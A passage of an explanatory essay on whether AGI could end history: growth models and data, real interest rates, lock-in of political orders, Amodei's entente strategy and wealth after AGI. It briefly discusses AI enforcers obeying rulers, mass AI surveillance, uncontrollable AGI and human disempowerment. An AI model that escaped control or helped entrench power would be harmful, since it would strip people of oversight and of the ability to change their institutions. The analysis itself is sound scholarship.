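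The same post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement mostly to weak links, which economists consider serious constraints. Timing seems at least as important, because AGI could take over nearly all cognitive work at once, while past machines took over tasks one at a time.

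Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of output. On that figure, making all of it free would raise output by roughly 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, or by 125% if the freed resources moved to other tasks. Spread over ten years, those gains would add 4 to 8 percentage points a year to normal growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, with no resources moving, the gain would be less than 2 points a year. An AGI confined to computers could therefore push growth in rich countries well above its recent range without making it explosive. Explosive growth would probably also require capable robots, or discoveries that made physical work much more productive.

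### Productivity, profits and jobs so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for early signs of explosive growth. If information technology were replacing other inputs, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and capital's share of income should rise. Information technology's share of total spending should also rise, even as its price falls. Most of the tests were negative, and the few trends that moved in the predicted direction were slow. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

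One of the signs has since strengthened. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American private-sector income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so language models can't explain much of the rise.

US productivity figures show no clear break from past growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.9% over the year to that quarter, which is close to the long-run average. Quarterly rates are volatile, and the bureau revises them. Even a lasting rise to 3% would only match the boom that computers and the internet brought between 1995 and 2004.

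Companies are adopting AI quickly, though most still don't use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than the year before, which suggests that using AI more widely hasn't yet changed most companies' results. The agents could still be useful, because companies usually pay for new systems before they benefit, and competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers.

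Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap in programming, where AI is strongest. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, making coding 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30% if coding is about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. The lag in downloads suggests that demand for new software is another limit.

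The clearest sign of AI's effect on the job market concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers in jobs that AI can do with workers in other jobs. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, up from 13% in the first version a year earlier. The effect is concentrated among beginners, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The researchers allow for changes that affect a whole company, but other causes, such as technology firms having hired too many people during the pandemic, are hard to rule out completely.

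This evidence rules out the idea that explosive growth has already begun. It also shows that people and companies are still weak links for today's AI, which needs supervision and can't learn a job over months. But it can't show how an AI without those weaknesses would affect growth. In the example of steady automation over a century, growth in the early decades would look ordinary whether or not machines eventually took over the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths that end in explosion and stagnation are indistinguishable for 75 years.

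### What interest rates imply

Market prices might reveal more, because they depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting explosive growth should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders can demand much higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

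The standard formula is

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Most investors would be unsure whether an explosion was coming. Suppose they think growth will be 2% for five years and might then jump to 30%. With the same values and continuous compounding, the ten-year real rate would be:

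| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

At the end of 2025, the ten-year real interest rate on US government bonds was a little under 2%. It had been about −1% in 2021, but most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release, as the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. In early 2000 it was above 4%. Bond investors at the end of 2025 therefore almost certainly didn't expect explosive growth within a few years. They could still have given it a 10% chance, because a chance that small would have had too little effect on the rate to detect. Bonds would still have been worth having in case growth didn't explode.

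Investors can be wrong, and few may have thought about AGI. The test also assumes that the people who buy bonds would share in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, everyone else might save more to protect themselves, which would hold rates down. Rates could also rise because AI companies borrow heavily for data centres, even if nobody expects explosive growth. High share prices for those companies can't replace the test, because a company can become extremely valuable by taking a large share of an economy that grows at 3%.

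## Could AGI fix a political or technical order for good?

History would end in the strict sense only if something important became final, and fast growth alone wouldn't do that. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument that AGI could. They count a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run future, previously uncertain, has narrowed to a much smaller set of possibilities. Extinction, a permanent state religion and a permanent democracy would all qualify.

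"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years. It says much less about how likely anyone is to build one. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, so its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

### How lock-in would work

A lasting institution has to preserve its purpose. Writing is a poor way to do this, since readers can't ask the writers about new cases. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. An AI could learn the views of an institution's founders in detail and then answer such questions.

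Digital memory also needn't decay. Suppose each copy of a file has a one in a thousand chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million. With seven copies it is about 35 in a trillion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

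The institution also has to act on its values. Governments now depend on officials and soldiers who have their own goals. AI could replace them, but only if developers can reliably give it the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough, because the AI needn't be superhuman and a government without rivals could accept slow, expensive safety checks.

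An AI's goals might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent that, the institution could restart the original version for each hard case, brief several copies differently and compare their answers. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of the argument than of the rest because they can't rule out every source of drift.

Lastly, nobody else can be strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. They then argue that AGI could remove the usual causes of political collapse:

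| What has ended or changed past orders | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing leaders | New leaders changed the course of Soviet and Chinese communism | AI doesn't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could outmatch anyone who gained from an invention, or halt invention |
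| Disloyal supporters | In August 1991, Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament | AI troops would obey |

Ageing may do less to end dictatorships than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Replacing human subordinates with loyal machines would be a bigger change. Amodei, in a passage quoted by the medical historian Mike Magee, writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, whereas "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits".

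Watching everybody would be expensive at first. In 2022 a customer could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched the computing power of a human brain, for about $10 an hour. Renting eight chips to watch each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would be enough, since the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

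Permanence is still a demanding standard. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order needs a yearly risk of collapse no higher than about one in 1.4 million. A regime that lasts 300 years on average has a yearly risk of about one in 300, nearly 5,000 times as high.

### An eternal 1991

Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, requires less than this. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies:

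1. The coalition secures its own supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. It turns this lead into military superiority.
3. It shares the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
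4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until giving up the contest suits them better than continuing it.

Amodei thinks that if all went well, democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He also hopes that AI would help dissidents in autocracies if their governments can't censor it. He imagines everybody carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

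Amodei says that even a temporary lead might be enough to secure a lasting one. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* doubts that having the best models would do it, because friends and enemies can often copy them quickly. The AI 2027 group estimated that China was only about seven months behind. Military superiority also requires new weapons, and the Pentagon might have to reform how it buys them. Arena Magazine also asks how China would react to an open plan for lasting American dominance, and whether the plan could start a war. That danger would be greatest if the plan seemed to be working, because a rival facing permanent inferiority would have a reason to act before it was too late.

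In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" even from the standpoint of American security. He thinks whoever wins a race to AGI may be unable to control what they have built.

The strategy also assumes that the democracies will stay democratic. Current Affairs objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies because of who currently commands the American military. Amodei has addressed part of this worry. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He is particularly concerned that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", because a leader could use them without anyone else's consent.

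Even if AGI could fix a political order for good, that order could still let voters replace their governments and rewrite their laws. Finnveden and colleagues allow for such an order, stable against everything except a few approved sources of change such as voting. It is much closer to Fukuyama's original thesis than a world that enforces one founder's opinions forever.

### When only property pays

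A social order could also become permanent without anyone planning it. People who own nothing can now rise by selling their work. If AI made human labour worthless, income would come only from property, and people without property would have no way to acquire any. The blogger L Rudolf L made this argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), warning of a society in which talent and ambition no longer change anyone's position. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that inequality would keep growing unless governments around the world taxed capital heavily.

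Simple arithmetic shows which positions would be fixed. Without wages, a family's wealth after t years is

W × (1 + s × r)^t

where W is its starting wealth, r is the return on it and s is the share of that return the family saves. If s and r are the same for everyone, a family that starts out a thousand times richer than another stays a thousand times richer. But small differences add up. Wealth that grows by 5% a year gains 61% on wealth that grows by 4% over fifty years, and 160% over a century. Owners also make bad investments and divide fortunes among their children. The ranking of the rich would therefore probably keep changing, while people who began with nothing would still have nothing unless somebody gave them a share.

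Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that the owners would be secure either. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he compares them to the landed aristocrats who lost their dominance when industry became more important than land. People who left every business decision to AI could lose control in a similar way.

Amodei considers wealth inequality a harder problem than unequal access to medicine. He suggests a universal basic income as part of the answer, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people according to some standard derived from human values. Fukuyama told Walker that a basic income will never be tenable, because people get their dignity from work and don't want to be paid merely for existing.

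Property rights last only as long as somebody enforces them, so a permanent class order would need a permanent political order to protect it. A majority with no property could vote to redistribute everything, or take it by force, unless machines loyal to the owners were guarding it.

### What could break a permanent order

Preserving a rule perfectly doesn't settle what it means. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it decided that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. Finnveden and colleagues would store the rule's text along with a mind that can interpret it. Amodei thinks AI may be the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements" repeatably. He suggests using it to monitor violations of rights, which would make constitutions "more self-enforcing".

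But an AI judge would have to learn about a changed world before ruling on it. If an institution's founders had told the judge to preserve democracy, it might have to decide whether a million copies of one AI should get a million votes. Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies of the judge could reach different answers after hearing the same arguments in a different order. As a last resort, the institution could forbid troublesome ideas, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. That might preserve its values but would leave it less able to deal with surprises.

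Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of one ending or permanently crippling human civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century. AI could survive many disasters that people couldn't, for example by running on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about cyberattacks, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution, though they don't expect an encounter for billions of years.

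Achieving dominance is probably the hardest condition to meet. No country today could disarm all its rivals, several of which have nuclear weapons. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could instead design an AI together and give it the power to enforce a compromise. Each side would have to be confident that the other had not hidden anything in the design.

Many past orders were also supposed to be final. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, Jupiter promises the Romans an empire without end, and the western half of their empire fell about five hundred years later. Amodei recalls that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past collapses are weak evidence if AGI removes the causes. That is reasonable only if they have listed all the important causes, and the founders of an order meant to be permanent might not discover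 a missing one until it brought the order down.

### New kinds of people

Fukuyama expects new technology to keep history going, most fundamentally because it could change human nature. If liberal democracy is the final system because it satisfies people as they are, people with a different nature might need a different system. He told Walker that human rights ultimately rest on human nature, so changing that nature would change the rights.

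He thinks this is most likely to happen through wealthy families who make their children genetically different. In the Middle Ages, aristocrats grew taller than the poor because they ate better, and this strengthened the belief that they deserved a higher rank. Engineered differences could lead to demands for separate classes of rights. Liberalism and democracy assume that people are equal, so neither would survive if most people came to accept such classes.

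Biotechnology could restart history, but it could also bring it closer to a standstill. Fukuyama opposes life extension because societies often change only when one generation replaces another, and he cites Castro and Franco as leaders who stayed too long. He also worries that governments might engineer people to be more compliant. Labour camps and propaganda failed to do this, he says, because they could not overcome human nature.

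He is more hesitant about AI, and compares predicting its effects to asking Thomas Edison what people would do with electricity. He suspects that computers and brains will gradually merge and that people will eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions. But he doubts that a superintelligence could design a better political order than liberal democracy. He thinks success depends, as in his example of the city water system, on local knowledge and on people who don't want to give up power. Policies that work in one Indian state can fail in another, so he expects new systems to come from trial and error. This is a good argument against expecting AI to find the best system, but a weaker one against lock-in, because a bad system can also last.

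### Could invention run out?

Technology could reach a final state, which Bostrom calls technological maturity, even if politics never did. But this requires the number of important capabilities to be finite. It would be impossible if there were an endless series of undiscovered forces and particles, each making new machines possible.

Known physics limits what any technology can do. No signal can travel faster than light, no heat engine can exceed the efficiency limit set by the temperatures it runs between, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A sphere of one-metre radius containing one kilogram of matter can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits of information, so its contents can be arranged in only finitely many ways.

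However, a finite number of possible designs can still be too many to try. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long and only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no civilisation could make and test them all. Improvements that matter might run out, once engines, computers and medicines are so close to their limits that a better design makes little difference. Mathematics wouldn't run out even then. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a computer could list the axioms.

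Research could also stop before everything useful had been found. Directly testing physics at the scale where gravity and quantum theory should meet would take particle collisions about 10¹⁵ times as energetic as those in today's largest accelerator. People might mistake such a barrier for the end of discovery. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

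If invention did run out, politics would lose one cause of change. Finnveden and colleagues think values might even stabilize on their own if technology were mature, people didn't die, and AI could serve any goal equally well. But people could still disagree about how to divide a finite supply of energy, who may have children, and whether an AI deserves a vote. They could also compete for things that better technology can't make more of, such as a particular office or a particular house by the sea.

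Culture depends even less on new inventions. Piano makers had settled most of the modern concert grand's design by the end of the nineteenth century, and most of the history of jazz came later.
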